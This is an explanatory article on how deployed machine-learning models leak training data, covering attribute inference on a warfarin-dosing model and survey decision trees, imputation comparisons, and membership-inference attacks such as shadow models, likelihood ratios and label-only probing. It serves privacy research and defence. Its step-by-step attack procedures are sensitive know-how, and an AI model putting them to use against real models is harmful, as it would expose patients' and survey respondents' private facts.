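# How deployed machine-learning models leak their training data: face identification and medical prediction

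## What a deployed model is and what it can reveal about its training data

A machine-learning model is a mathematical function with internal numbers, called parameters, that a computer has adjusted until the function fits a collection of examples, called the training data. When those examples describe people, as face photographs and patient files do, the finished model can disclose something about those people to someone who never sees the records. Researchers knew of this problem in published statistics before they looked for it in machine learning. In 2003 Irit Dinur and Kobbi Nissim showed that an attacker can reconstruct individual records from aggregate results if the results are numerous and accurate enough. In 2008 Nils Homer and colleagues devised a test for whether one individual's DNA was present in a pooled sample. From about 2014 computer scientists began studying the same problem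 in trained models, first in one for dosing a blood thinner, and soon afterwards in face recognition and the prediction services that cloud companies sell.

### From patient records to a cloud service

A hypothetical hospital wants to predict which patients will be readmitted within thirty days of discharge. It has 10,000 past records, each listing a patient's age, blood pressure, diagnoses and drugs, along with whether the patient was readmitted. The model is a function h(x; θ) that takes one patient's details x and the parameters θ and returns the probability of readmission.

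Training is the search for a good θ. *An Overview of Privacy in Machine Learning* (De Cristofaro, 2020) describes the usual method, stochastic gradient descent. The computer picks a record or a small batch of records and calculates the loss, a number that measures how far the model's predictions are from the true outcomes. It then shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that reduces the loss, and repeats this with other records until the loss is small enough. The developer checks the result on a test set, which must share no records with the training data, and from then on θ stays fixed. A neural network trained this way contains no table of patients, but each shift was calculated from particular patients' records, and the procedure does not separate the effect of the disease from the effect of details specific to those patients.

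The hospital can run the model itself or pay a cloud provider for "machine learning as a service". *Membership Inference Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (Shokri, Stronati and colleagues, 2016) describes how this worked at Google and Amazon at the time. The customer uploaded a dataset, the service trained a model, and the customer's software sent it queries through a programming interface. Google hid every detail of the model from the customer who had supplied the data, and neither company let customers download it. De Cristofaro notes that some other providers allowed downloads, but query-only access was much more common. Image classification cost roughly $1 to $10 per thousand queries in 2020, or $100 to $1,000 for 100,000 queries, so price alone is a weak barrier to someone who wants to probe a model.

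Deployed models differ in what they return for a query. The hospital's predictor might return only a label ("high risk"), or the label with a confidence score of 0.83. A model that chooses among many classes can return a score for each class, and the scores add up to one.

A face identifier takes a photograph and returns a name with a score. Engineers build such systems in two ways, and the choice affects whose data could leak. A face classifier has one class per person, so one trained on, for example, twenty labelled photographs of each of 500 employees outputs a list of 500 scores. A matching service reduces each face to an embedding, a list of numbers, and looks for the closest embedding among people whom the customer has enrolled. Rekognition, from Amazon's cloud business AWS, is a matching service. When it enrols a face, it stores a feature vector and discards the picture, according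 to AWS's *IndexFaces* documentation. A search returns the enrolled faces that resemble the photograph, most similar first, and drops those below a similarity threshold, which AWS's *SearchFacesByImage* lists as 80% by default. In a sample response in AWS's *Use SearchFacesByImage*, the best match has a similarity of 97.9. The same entry has a "Confidence" field, at 99.9996, which measures only the confidence that the software has detected a face. For celebrities, AWS has an operation that returns the name itself with a match confidence in percent. The people enrolled in a matching service may not be among those whose photographs trained the underlying network, so a leak about one group does not necessarily expose the other.

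### Access and attackers

An attacker with black-box access can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the parameters. Label-only access is a narrower form of black-box access in which the service returns only a label, such as "high risk" or a person's name, without a score. An attacker with white-box access has the model itself and can read its parameters and compute gradients, which measure how the output would change if an input or a parameter changed slightly.

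Definitions of "white-box" differ slightly. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Machine Learning*, the taxonomy of the US standards institute NIST, use the term only for an attacker who knows the training data as well as the model, a worst case that is useful for testing defences. Jegorova, Kaul and colleagues (2021), in *Survey*, require only full access to the model, which is the more common definition. Both also include cases between white-box and black-box, such as an attacker who knows a network's architecture but not its parameters.

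The most ordinary attacker is a customer, who gets black-box or label-only access by paying for queries or using an app that passes them on. Jegorova and colleagues distinguish the curious user, who follows the rules but may still come across leaked information, from the malicious user, who designs queries to extract it. An insider, such as an engineer, can copy the model file but has no permission to open patient records. Someone who can already open the records doesn't need to attack the model. The cloud operator controls the machine that runs the model. Unless special protections are in place, it can inspect the model and every query, so it may learn about the current patient from the query and about past patients from the model. Anyone who holds a leaked, stolen or openly published copy has white-box access indefinitely, with no query limit and no log.

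Jegorova and colleagues point out a less obvious risk, that the supplier of the training software could obtain the training data. Researchers have designed models to memorise their training data while still performing reasonably well at tasks such as face recognition. If a hospital trained such a model on its own records and returned it to the supplier, it would also be giving the supplier records.

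A customer can also gain a higher level of access through model extraction, which involves sending the model many queries and training a copy on the answers. Wang and Luan (2026) point out in *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* that a successful copy enables attacks on the training data, because the attacker can examine the copy freely. Cryptographic methods can keep the records hidden from everyone during training, but Vassilev and colleagues stress that the finished model may still leak them through its answers.

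### Four kinds of leak

- In attribute inference, the attacker combines the model with partial knowledge of a person to guess a sensitive fact, as Fredrikson, Lantz and colleagues (2014), in *Privacy in Pharmacogenetics*, did when they predicted patients' genetic markers from a warfarin-dosing model and some demographic details.
- In membership inference, the attacker decides whether a given record was in the training data, which amounts to a diagnosis if the training data hold only patients with one disease.
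- In reconstruction, the attacker recovers a likeness of the data, such as the face that a classifier associates with a name or the face behind a stored embedding.
- In repetition of records, a generative model (one that produces text or images) puts out a training record or a near copy, for example an X-ray complete with the handwritten notes on the original film.

Different papers use different names for these attacks. Fredrikson and colleagues called their attack "model inversion", a term most later authors use only for reconstructing faces and other inputs. Vassilev and colleagues also list property inference, which recovers a fact about the training set as a whole, such as the share of patients with a certain condition.

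### Overfitting and memorisation

A model overfits when it does much better on its training data than on new data from the same population. If the hospital's predictor is correct for 99% of the patients in its training data and 80% of those in the test set, the 19-point gap indicates overfitting. According to Jegorova and colleagues, typical causes are training for too long and using a large model on a small dataset.

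Memorisation concerns single records. It means that the model's behaviour depends on a particular record beyond what similar records would have taught it, and a subtraction expresses this:

memorisation of a record = (score for its true outcome after training with the record) − (score for the same outcome after training without it)

Both scores are averages over many training runs, because training involves random choices. For example, a 78-year-old with heart failure who was readmitted to hospital might get a readmission score of 0.82 when her record is in the training data and 0.81 when it isn't. The difference is only 0.01 because she resembles hundreds of other patients in the data, so the model has memorised almost nothing about her. A 34-year-old with a rare metabolic disorder who was also readmitted might get 0.70 with his record and only 0.10 without it, because the other patients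 his age look healthy. His record alone accounts for the difference of 0.60.

A developer who watches only the gap between training and test accuracy can miss the second patient. Suppose the model has memorised fifty such patients out of 10,000, gets all of them right, and would have got all of them wrong had their records been absent. Memorising them widens the gap by half a percentage point, which is too little to be considered overfitting. Jegorova and colleagues report that overfitting is sufficient but not necessary to help an attacker, that memorisation can begin before overfitting does, and that stable models which generalise well can also leak.

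Vassilev and colleagues cite theoretical work by Vitaly Feldman showing that a learning algorithm may have to memorise some training labels to come close to the best possible accuracy on new cases, so memorisation isn't always a mistake that better engineering would remove. The intuition is that when many cases are rare, the only example of a type is also the only source of knowledge about it. The model's dependence on the 34-year-old's record helps the next patient with that metabolic disorder but puts the 34-year-old's privacy at risk.

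### Population inference and leakage about individuals

Shokri and colleagues note that no useful model can satisfy a stricter rule, that nobody should learn more about the person described in a query than they could have known without the model. The statistician Tore Dalenius proposed something close to this rule in the 1970s. For example, if a model has learned a strong link between a visible trait and a genetic disease, the link holds across the whole population, so anyone who knows it can draw conclusions about a stranger whose data the developer never had.

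*The Promise of Differential Privacy* (Dwork, 2011) gives the standard illustration. A medical study finds that smoking causes cancer, and the insurance premiums of Mary, a smoker, rise as a result. They would rise whether or not she took part in the study, so she was harmed by the finding rather than by her participation. (The finding may also help her, if it leads her to quit smoking.) A privacy leak in the narrower sense occurs only when someone is worse off because the analyst used their own record.

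*Guidelines for Implementing and Auditing Differentially Private Systems* (2020) turns this into a comparison of two worlds. In world A, an analyst uses your data, and in world B, the analyst does the same work without it. If you would suffer a harm in world B too, contributing your data did not cause it. Differential privacy, a mathematical limit on how much one record can change any outcome, is based on this comparison. *Bayesian and Frequentist Semantics for Common Variations of Differential Privacy* (2022) makes the same distinction for a census respondent called Jessie. Results that Jessie's record did not affect can support guesses based on Jessie's community, but they cannot show how Jessie differs from it.

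*An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* (2023) points out that the estimated risk for a smoker who took part in a study reflects both general knowledge and the smoker's own data. The subtraction that measures memorisation separates the two. The 78-year-old's record contributed only 0.01 to her score of 0.82, while the 34-year-old's contributed 0.60 to his score of 0.70. An attacker could turn that 0.60 into a leak about him.

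Not everyone accepts that the rest is harmless to privacy. *Individual Privacy vs Population Privacy* (2010) reports an experiment in which a classifier trained with differential privacy predicted private facts about as accurately for people who had contributed no data as for those who had. Nobody could have made those predictions without the released data, so by Dalenius's standard they are a disclosure. The same dispute arose over the 2020 US census, when Kenny and colleagues found that they could predict voters' race from name and address as accurately with the protected data as with the older data. In reply, Bun, Desfontaines and colleagues argued in *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation* (2021) that the method was working as intended, and that to count such a prediction as a breach "is to define science to be a privacy attack". The prediction describes a relationship between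 surnames, places and ethnicity, and it changes when the person moves house.

No change to the hospital's training procedure could stop the predictor from revealing that heart failure raises the risk of readmission, short of making it useless. The harm from such population inference can still be real. *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment* acknowledges that a statistical agency would probably withdraw a data product that foreign intelligence agencies were exploiting, on policy grounds, even though no prohibited disclosure had occurred. Population inference calls for rules about who may query a model and what they may do with the answers. *What to Consider When Considering Differential Privacy for Policy* (2024) likewise suggests policies on data use to cover threats that differential privacy does not address.

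The distinction is less clear for faces than for patient records. The class "high risk" in the hospital's predictor covers thousands of people, so a general picture of the class identifies nobody. In a face classifier, the class may be one woman, so a general picture of the class is a picture of her. Removing one of her twenty photographs from the training data changes very little, so by the two-worlds test that photograph has leaked almost nothing, but a model trained without any of the twenty can't reveal her face. The test therefore needs to state whether its unit is the record or the person, and for faces it should be the person.

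A genome carries information about close relatives, so a patient who withdraws a genetic record may leave some of the same information in a sister's record.

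## Inferring a patient's hidden attributes from a medical prediction

Warfarin is a widely prescribed blood thinner that is difficult to dose. The right amount can differ tenfold between patients, and a mistake can lead to a stroke or uncontrolled bleeding. Two genes, VKORC1 and CYP2C9, together with age and height, account for 54% of the variation in dose, so researchers have built many models that predict a patient's dose from genes, background and medical history. They often publish the model in a journal but keep the patients' records private. In 2014 Fredrikson and colleagues tested whether someone with access to such a model could use it to infer a patient's genes from their dose.

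### The warfarin attack

The records came from an international consortium that had collected them at 21 sites in nine countries. They were already public in de-identified form, so the researchers could use them as a stand-in for private hospital data and check every guess against the truth. They fitted the model to 2,644 patients and kept another 853 for validation. The model was a linear regression, which adds up a contribution from each fact about the patient:

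predicted dose = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d

Each x is a fact such as age, height or a genetic variant, each w is the weight the model gives that fact, and b is a constant.

The attacker wants to know which variant of VKORC1 the patient has (G/G, A/G or A/A), or which of six variants of CYP2C9. The attacker needs only black-box access to the model, but also knows the patient's stable dose, the dose that eventually kept the patient's clotting in the target range. In one version of the test, the attacker also knows basic demographics such as age, race, height and weight. In another, the attacker knows everything in the record except the two genotypes. The attacker also knows how common each value of each variable is and how large the model's errors tend to be, statistics that researchers commonly publish with a model. The stable dose is probably the hardest item for a stranger to get, though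 a pharmacist or a relative might know it.

The attack tries each possible genotype in turn. The attacker fills in the patient's record with that genotype, asks the model for a dose, and calculates a weight:

weight of a genotype = (how common it is) × (how probable the patient's real dose is, given the predicted one)

The attacker guesses the genotype with the largest weight. If other facts are missing too, the attacker tries every combination of their possible values and adds up the weights for each genotype.

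As an invented example, suppose a patient's stable dose is 25 mg a week and the model's errors follow a Gaussian (bell-shaped) curve with a standard deviation of 8 mg. The fit is exp(−(real dose − predicted dose)² / (2 × 8²)), which equals 1 for a perfect prediction and falls towards 0 as the prediction gets worse.

| Genotype | Prior share | Predicted dose (mg a week) | Fit to the real dose | Weight | Probability |
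|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| G/G | 0.4 | 42 | 0.105 | 0.042 | 8% |
| A/G | 0.4 | 32 | 0.682 | 0.273 | 54% |
| A/A | 0.2 | 22 | 0.932 | 0.186 | 37% |

The last column shows each weight divided by the sum of the three. A/A fits the dose best, but A/G is twice as common, which makes it the most likely genotype overall. Without the dose and the model, the attacker could only have guessed between G/G and A/G, and would have been right 40% of the time.

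The attack's success depends on how much the genotype changes the prediction. If the model had predicted 33, 32 and 31 mg for the three genotypes, the probabilities would have been 36%, 41% and 23%, hardly different from the priors. Samuel Yeom and colleagues call this factor influence, and show in *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning* (2017) that both influence and overfitting are clearly related to how well such attacks work.

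Fredrikson and colleagues prove that no attacker with the same information can make fewer errors on average than their method does. The proof treats the patient's attributes as independent, because the attacker knows how common each value is but not how often values occur together. Attributes are often correlated in real populations, as race and genotype are, so an attacker who knew the correlations could make fewer errors.

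### How well it worked

Always guessing the most common VKORC1 variant is correct for 36% of patients. The attack was correct for up to 58%, a gain of 22 percentage points. The attack, which used a model built to recommend doses, was only about 5 points less accurate than a linear model the researchers trained on the same data solely to predict the genotype. Both were wrong for more than a third of patients.

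The attack failed on the gene CYP2C9. One variant is so common that always guessing it gives the right answer 75% of the time, and neither the attack nor the purpose-built model did better. A developer therefore can't infer the risk for one gene from the risk for another, even within the same model.

The researchers also ran the attack on the 853 validation patients, whose records were not used to train the model. For VKORC1, the attack was 3 points less accurate on these patients than on the training patients (the paper's introduction puts the gap at 4%). On a second measure, which gives more credit for recognising rare genotypes, the gap was 4 points. For CYP2C9, the two gaps were 1.5 and 2 points. These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance, because the training patients were still easier to predict on average when the researchers redrew the split between training and validation patients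 100 times.

### Survey answers from decision trees

The warfarin model combines data from all its patients into one short list of weights, so any single patient has little room to stand out. A patient can stand out much more in a decision tree, which sorts people through a series of questions until each person reaches the end of a path. The tree then predicts the most common outcome among the training records that ended up there, and some paths may hold only a handful of people.

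Fredrikson, Jha and Ristenpart, in *Model Inversion Attacks that Exploit Confidence Information and Basic Countermeasures* (2015), attacked trees of this kind on BigML, a cloud service with a public gallery of models. (The same paper contains the first attack to reconstruct faces from a face classifier.) One tree was trained on a survey about how Americans like their steak, which also asked whether respondents had ever cheated on a partner. The other was trained on the General Social Survey, a long-running study of US residents, and its inputs included whether the person had watched a pornographic film in the past year. After dropping incomplete records, they had 332 people from the first survey and 16,127 from the second. They tried to recover each person's sensitive answer from that person's other answers.

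The first attack used the warfarin algorithm but replaced the Gaussian error with a table of how often the tree confused one outcome with another. About 14% of the people it labelled as cheaters had answered no, and about 61% of its "yes" guesses about pornography were wrong.

BigML let a tree's owner choose whether other users could download it or only query it. A downloaded tree included the number of training records that had followed each path. Suppose an attacker knows everything about a respondent except her answer on infidelity, and that a "yes" would send her record down a path that twelve training records followed, while a "no" would send it down a path that only one followed. The counts favour "yes", and they contain information about combinations of answers that the general frequency of infidelity doesn't.

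With the counts, the attack produced no false positives in either survey, but it missed most of the people it was looking for. It identified 21.1% of those who had admitted cheating and 0.7% of those who had watched pornography, or about twelve people in the steak survey and about twenty in the social survey. For those few, the breach of privacy was worse than any in the warfarin study, because an attacker who knew they had taken part could be nearly certain of the answer. Average accuracy barely reflects this. In the steak survey it rose only from 82.9%, for always guessing "no", to 86.4%.

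To test whether being in the training data made people more vulnerable, the researchers trained 100 new trees for each survey on random halves of the data and ran the attack on both halves. For people in the training half, precision (the share of "yes" guesses that are correct) was higher by as much as 70%, and recall (the share of true "yes" answers found) by as much as 20%. The perfect precision therefore applies only to people the attacker already knows are in the training data, and the same calculation is much less reliable for anyone else.

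### Is this a leak or just statistics?

The warfarin attack doesn't rely on the patient being in the training data, and anyone who knew how VKORC1 affects the dose could do the same calculation for someone outside it. Frank McSherry, one of the inventors of differential privacy, answered such attacks in a 2016 blog post titled "Statistical inference considered harmful". *Statistical Inference is Not a Privacy Violation*, the census experts' letter, made much the same argument five years later. The University of Pennsylvania account pennmkse credited McSherry in a tweet with distinguishing "your secrets" from "secrets about you". A genotype that can be inferred from a patient's dose and published pharmacology would be a secret about the patient, since keeping the patient's record out of the study wouldn't protect it. Shmatikov, who helped to develop the first membership inference attacks on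 machine-learning models, also asked in lecture slides on the warfarin attack whether inference breaches privacy at all, and recommended McSherry's post.

Comparing the attack's results on training and validation patients helps test the objection. For VKORC1, the attack gained up to 22 percentage points over guessing, and about 3 of them depended on the patient having been in the training data. Roughly 19 points would therefore remain for someone who had never taken part, so the objection applies to most of the gain. The other 3 points, about 80 extra correct guesses among 2,644 patients, are a leak about individuals even by McSherry's standard. That leak disappeared when Fredrikson and colleagues trained the model with strong differential privacy, though this also made its dosing worse. The objection is much weaker for the decision trees, where most of the attack's precision depended on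 participation.

Yeom and colleagues, including Fredrikson and Jha, who had worked on the warfarin attack, defined the attacker's advantage as the attack's accuracy on people in the training data minus its accuracy on people outside it. By that definition, the 22-point gain falls to 3 points.

Some of the 22-point gain may also come from the patient's race, age and dose, which the attacker used along with the model and the guesser who scored 36% ignored. A fairer comparison would give both of them these facts but only the attacker the model.

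### Attack against imputation

*Are Attribute Inference Attacks Just Imputation?* (Jayaraman and Evans, 2022) compared these attacks with imputation, the routine statistical practice of filling in missing values from the values that are present. Survey researchers have studied imputation since the 1970s without regarding it as a threat to privacy. Jayaraman and Evans trained one neural network on 50,000 hospital records from Texas to predict which of 100 surgical procedures a patient had, and another on 50,000 US census records to predict income. They then tested attackers with access to the models against an imputer who had the same sample of other people's records but no access to the models.

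One of the attacks they tested came from *Are Your Sensitive Attributes Private?* (2022), where Shagufta Mehnaz and colleagues presented it as a large improvement on earlier methods. The attacker queries the model with each possible value of the hidden attribute and compares the predictions with the outcome, which the attacker already knows. If the model predicts the known outcome for only one value, the attacker picks that value. If it does so for all of them, the attacker picks the value with the highest confidence score, and if it does so for none, the value with the lowest. A version that needs only labels worked about as well, so hiding the scores would not stop the attack. Mehnaz and colleagues also found that the attack exposed some groups, such as those defined by gender or race, more than others.

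These attacks did poorly compared with imputation. When the hidden attribute was whether a hospital patient was Hispanic, imputation was right 72% of the time, the same as always answering "no". Three black-box attacks scored between 58% and 64%. A fourth, which had imputation built into it, reached 74%. Jayaraman and Evans did not run the warfarin attack itself, relying instead on the finding by Mehnaz and colleagues that the newer attack beats it. They concluded that none of the earlier methods had shown a leak beyond what imputation could infer.

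They argued that average accuracy is the wrong measure of whether the models are safe, because the person at risk usually has the rare value and an attacker needs to be right only about the people accused. They therefore had each attacker name the 100 patients most likely to be Hispanic and counted how many were. They also designed a white-box attack, which finds the ten neurons (the network's internal units) whose activity correlates most strongly with the hidden value, then reads those neurons for each target. The table gives the share of the 100 guesses that were correct. Random guessing would score 28%.

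| Other patients' records the attacker holds | Imputation without the model | Imputation with black-box access | Imputation with white-box access |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 62% | 60% | 64% |
| 500 | 39% | 42% | 51% |
| 50 | 24% | 33% | 50% |

An attacker with 5,000 records already knew enough about the population that access to the model gave no measurable advantage. With only 50 records, imputation did worse than chance, and white-box access doubled the attacker's success. Black-box access helped less, and in most of the experiments its advantage was within the margin of error. The census data gave similar results. When the attacker had 500 records from sparsely populated areas, about 46% of the people imputation identified as Asian were Asian, compared with about 85% of those identified by the white-box attack.

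In these cases the model revealed information about the population, not about particular patients. To check this, Jayaraman and Evans looked at patients whom the white-box attack had flagged as Hispanic with high confidence but imputation had rated as unlikely to be Hispanic. There were 76 in an average run, of whom about 39 were Hispanic, so even these confident guesses were wrong about half the time. The researchers deleted the 39 records and trained the model again. About 23 of the 39 patients remained exposed even though the new model had never used their records, and about 11 others were newly exposed. The total fell only from 39 to 34, a difference that could be chance.

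Training with differential privacy did not help either. The white-box attack was right about 49% of the time for patients in the training data and 48% for patients outside it. Differential privacy is meant to make these rates nearly equal. Yeom and colleagues, and later Benjamin Zhao and colleagues, had argued that attribute inference fails wherever membership inference fails. That is true if success is measured by how much more accurate the attack is for patients in the training data than for others. But even when there is no difference, an attacker can still use the model to guess a sensitive fact about patients in both groups.

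This is also the main reply to McSherry. Jayaraman and Evans accept that releasing a model adds no risk when the facts about the population are already public and anyone could impute the answer. The warfarin model comes close to that case because pharmacologists had published a great deal about VKORC1 and warfarin. A hospital chain's model of its own patients may be different, since outsiders might have no other source for the patterns it has learned.

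The dispute is partly about what "privacy" should cover, but the choice of protection depends on how the exposure arises. A survey respondent could have avoided the extra exposure in the BigML trees by refusing to take part, and the trees' owners could have reduced it by withholding the path counts. Withholding a record does not protect a Texas patient whose ethnicity the network reveals through population patterns. That patient's protection depends on limits to who can obtain the model and what it discloses.

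## How to test whether a person's record was used in training

In membership inference, unlike attribute inference, the attacker usually has the complete record, including the outcome. Researchers measure the attacker's success with a game. A referee trains a model on a random sample of records, then tosses a coin to decide whether to give the attacker one of those records (a member) or a fresh record from the same population (a non-member). The attacker must decide whether the record was in the training data.

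Nearly every attack calculates a score for the record and labels it a "member" of the training data if the score passes a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of training records that get this label, and the false-positive rate is the share of other records that get it. A stricter threshold lowers both rates, but in a good attack the false-positive rate falls much faster.

### The loss threshold

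Training reduces a model's loss on the training records, so a low loss suggests a member. In *Privacy Risk in Machine Learning*, Yeom and colleagues turn this into an attack that needs one query. Suppose the loss can never exceed some number B. The attacker calculates the loss on the record and answers "non-member" with probability loss/B. On average, non-members get that answer more often than members do, and the difference is the attacker's advantage:

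advantage = true-positive rate − false-positive rate = (average loss on new records − average loss on training records) / B

The expression in brackets is the generalisation gap. If a wrong prediction counts as a loss of 1 and a correct one as 0, then B is 1, and the advantage equals training accuracy minus test accuracy. In this case, the attacker labels every record that the model predicts correctly as a member. The hospital's predictor has a training accuracy of 99% and a test accuracy of 80%, so the advantage is 0.19. On an even mix of members and non-members, the attacker would be right 59.5% of the time, but would wrongly label 80% of the non-members as members.

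Any model with a generalisation gap leaks some information about membership. Differential privacy limits the advantage any attacker can gain. A more practical version of the attack compares the record's loss with the model's average training loss, which developers often publish. Yeom and colleagues tested this version on three standard image collections, and it found over 99% of the members in each. Its "member" answers were correct 50.5% of the time for MNIST (handwritten digits), 69.4% for CIFAR-10 (small photographs of ten kinds of object) and 87.4% for CIFAR-100 (the same with 100 kinds).

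### Shadow models

Shokri and colleagues had already published a more laborious attack, in which the attacker learns from examples how a model treats its own training data:

1. The attacker gathers records that resemble the target model's training data.
2. The attacker trains several shadow models on different samples of these records, using the same algorithm or the same cloud service as the target's owner. The attacker chose the samples, and so knows the members of each one.
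3. The attacker sends each shadow model its own training records and an equal number of other records, and labels the resulting lists of confidence scores "in" or "out".
4. For each class that the target model can predict, the attacker trains a classifier to tell "in" lists from "out" lists.
5. The attacker sends the target record to the target model and passes the scores to the classifier for the record's true class.

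The researchers tested this on Google and Amazon models that sorted shoppers into 100 groups, each trained on 10,000 purchase records. Half of the test records were members. In the median group, 94% of the "member" answers were correct for Google's model and 74% for Amazon's in its default setting, and the attack found almost all the members. (The paper's introduction calls these figures accuracy, but its results give them as precision.)

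An attacker who has no similar records for the first step can use published statistics about the population, or make records up with the target model's help. To make up a record, the attacker starts from a random one, changes some of its features at random, and keeps the changes that raise the model's score for a chosen class. With shadow models trained on 30,000 such records, 90% of the attack's "member" answers about Google's model were correct, but it found only 53% of the members. Each made-up record took 156 queries on average, or about 4.7 million in total. At 2020 prices for image classification, those queries would cost between $4,700 and $47,000.

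Shokri and colleagues had Google's service train a model on 10,000 Texas hospital records to predict which of 100 procedures a patient had, the same task as in the imputation experiments. With ten shadow models, 66% of the records the attack labeled "member" had been used in training. For more than 20 of the procedures, the figure was above 85%. The model was mediocre, predicting the right procedure for 67% of its training patients and 52% of others.

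The size of the generalisation gap did not fully explain the leaks. The purchase model trained on Amazon's service, set to make more passes over the data, had a gap of 50 points, compared with 34 points for Google's. Yet the attack's median precision was lower on the Amazon model, at 84%.

### Why average accuracy misleads

All these figures come from even mixes of members and non-members, which few attackers would face. Suppose someone holds the files of 10,000 patients, of whom 100, or 1%, were in the training data. A broad attack with a true-positive rate of 60% and a false-positive rate of 40% flags 60 members and 3,960 non-members. A flagged patient then has a 60/4,020, or about 1.5%, chance of being a member, barely above the original 1%. A selective attack with rates of 5% and 0.1% flags 5 members and about 10 non-members, so a flagged patient has about a 34% chance of being a member.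 On an even mix, however, the broad attack is right 60% of the time and the selective one only 52%.

The general rule, where the prior is the probability of membership before the attack, is:

probability of membership = (prior × true-positive rate) / (prior × true-positive rate + (1 − prior) × false-positive rate)

On an even mix of members and non-members, about 94% of the "member" answers from the attack on Google's purchase model were correct. By this rule, about 13% would be correct at a prior of 1%. The right prior depends on what the attacker knows, and it may be much higher than 1% for someone who knows that a patient attended the hospital in the relevant years. At a prior of 50%, a "member" answer from the broad attack gives a 60% probability that the record was used in training, and one from the selective attack gives 98%.

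Carlini, Chien and colleagues (2021) argue in *Membership Inference Attacks From First Principles* that researchers should report an attack's true-positive rate at a very low false-positive rate, such as 0.1%. They point out that an attack that identifies 0.1% of users with certainty and guesses about the rest has the same average accuracy as one that is right 50.05% of the time about everyone, but only the first threatens anyone's privacy.

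They then tested the loss threshold on a CIFAR-10 model. The attack was right about 60% of the time. It rated the images with the lowest losses as the most likely members, but only 48% of the lowest 1% were members. All of the 1% with the highest losses were non-members. A high loss can thus be good evidence that a person's record was not used in training, but even the lowest losses identified members no better than chance.

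### The likelihood-ratio attack

The loss threshold fails because some records are easy to predict whether or not the model trained on them. Carlini and colleagues instead compare each record with itself. They train many shadow models, half of them with the target record and half without it, and note the score p that each one gives to the record's true outcome. Scores bunch up near 0 and 1, so they convert them to a scale on which they roughly follow a bell curve:

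φ(p) = log(p / (1 − p))

They fit one bell curve to the models trained with the record, with mean μ_in and variance σ_in², and another to the models trained without it, with mean μ_out and variance σ_out². Finally, they query the target model and compare the heights of the two curves at its score:

Λ = N(φ(p); μ_in, σ_in²) / N(φ(p); μ_out, σ_out²)

N is the height of the bell curve. A Λ of 50 means that the observed score is fifty times as likely if the record was in the training data as if it was not. The Neyman–Pearson lemma shows that no test can correctly identify a larger share of training records at a given false-positive rate than a threshold on this kind of ratio. The attack only approximates the ideal test, because it reduces the model to its score on one record and assumes that the curves are bell-shaped.

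The two patients from the hospital example show how this test differs from the loss threshold. The 34-year-old's average score was 0.70 with his record in the training data and 0.10 without it. The 78-year-old's was 0.82 with her record and 0.81 without it. Suppose the deployed model gives him 0.75 and her 0.85. Judged by loss, she is more likely to be a member. If each bell curve is centred on the patient's average score and has a standard deviation of 1 on the converted scale, Λ is about 220 for him and 1.02 for her. With a prior of 1%, the probability of membership rises to about 69% for him and stays at 1% for her.

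Carlini and colleagues compared their attack with earlier ones on CIFAR-10, training 256 shadow models on random halves of the data.

| Attack | Accuracy on an even mix | True-positive rate at 0.1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Loss threshold | 59.4% | 0.0% |
| Shokri and colleagues | 59.6% | 0.3% |
| Likelihood ratio | 63.8% | 8.4% |

The improvement looks small when measured by accuracy, but if 1% of the candidate records were in the training data, an attacker with these rates would be right about 46% of the time when identifying a record as a member. The true-positive rate was 27.6% on CIFAR-100 and only 1.4% on a language model trained on Wikipedia text.

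An attacker who has to train new models for every target needs a lot of computing time. Each CIFAR model took six minutes to train, so training 256 of them one after another would take about 26 hours. In an "offline" version, the attacker uses only models trained without the record, which can be prepared in advance, and checks whether the target model's score is suspiciously high for a non-member. Carlini and colleagues report that this version finds at most 20% fewer members at the same false-positive rate. Other researchers who ran their code got much weaker results from the offline version.

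The attacker doesn't need to know exactly how the owner trained the model. Using shadow models with a different architecture reduced the true-positive rate only slightly, for example from 5% to 4% for one publicly available network. The attack worked equally well when the shadow models shared no training data with the target, but less well when their data came from a different source. This could matter to an attacker who has one hospital's records and wants to test another hospital's model. White-box access adds little, according to *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026), because the loss on a record is already the strongest single clue to its membership.

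### Cheaper attacks and attacks without scores

An attacker needs many shadow models to fit a bell curve but only a few to estimate an average. *Low-Cost High-Power Membership Inference Attacks* (Zarifzadeh, Liu and Shokri, 2023) uses this in an attack called RMIA. The attacker divides the target model's score for the record by the average score from a few shadow models, called reference models in the paper. The attacker then calculates the same ratio for many other people from the population, and finds the share whose ratio is lower than the original record's. If that share is high enough, the attacker concludes that the record was used in training. A stricter setting counts only people whose ratio is lower by a chosen factor.

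If half of the reference models include the 34-year-old's record, his average score is 0.40 and his ratio is 0.75/0.40, or about 1.9. The 78-year-old's ratio is 0.85/0.815, or 1.04. If 99.9% of the comparison patients have a ratio below 1.9, the attacker can classify the 34-year-old's record as training data and expect a false-positive rate of about 0.1%. The attacker needs the comparison patients because all the ratios may be somewhat above or below 1 for reasons unrelated to membership, for example because the target model is generally more confident than the reference models. An offline version of the test uses only reference models trained without the target's record and adjusts their average score upwards.

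With a single reference model, the offline version of RMIA found 1.19% of a CIFAR-10 model's training records at a false-positive rate of 0.01%, compared with 0.48% for the offline likelihood-ratio attack. With 254 models and the full version of both attacks, RMIA found 4.3% and the likelihood-ratio attack found 3.4%, a gap no larger than the variation between target models. RMIA's main advantage is therefore that it needs less computation, so an attacker who can train hundreds of models gains less by choosing it.

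All the attacks so far work best when the service returns a score. If it returns only a label, the attacker can still guess that every correctly labelled record is a member, which is the simplest form of the loss threshold. In *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks*, Choquette-Choo, Tramèr and colleagues (2020) get more information from the labels by changing the record slightly and checking whether the label changes. In a simple linear model, a record's distance from the decision boundary, where the label changes, carries the same information as the score. The researchers expected something similar in neural networks, with training records lying further from the boundary on average.

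For photographs, Choquette-Choo and colleagues' attack searches for the closest altered version of the image that the model labels differently. With about 2,500 queries per image, it matched an attack that could see the model's confidence scores. For patient records made up of yes-or-no entries, it flips entries at random and counts how often the label stays the same. On the Texas hospital data, this took 10,000 queries per patient and was right 80.3% of the time. An attack with scores was right 84.0% of the time, and guessing that a record was used in training whenever the model labeled it correctly was right 73.9% of the time. The researchers estimate that 2,500 queries cost about 25 cents. At the higher prices listed for 2020, they would cost $2.50 to $25.

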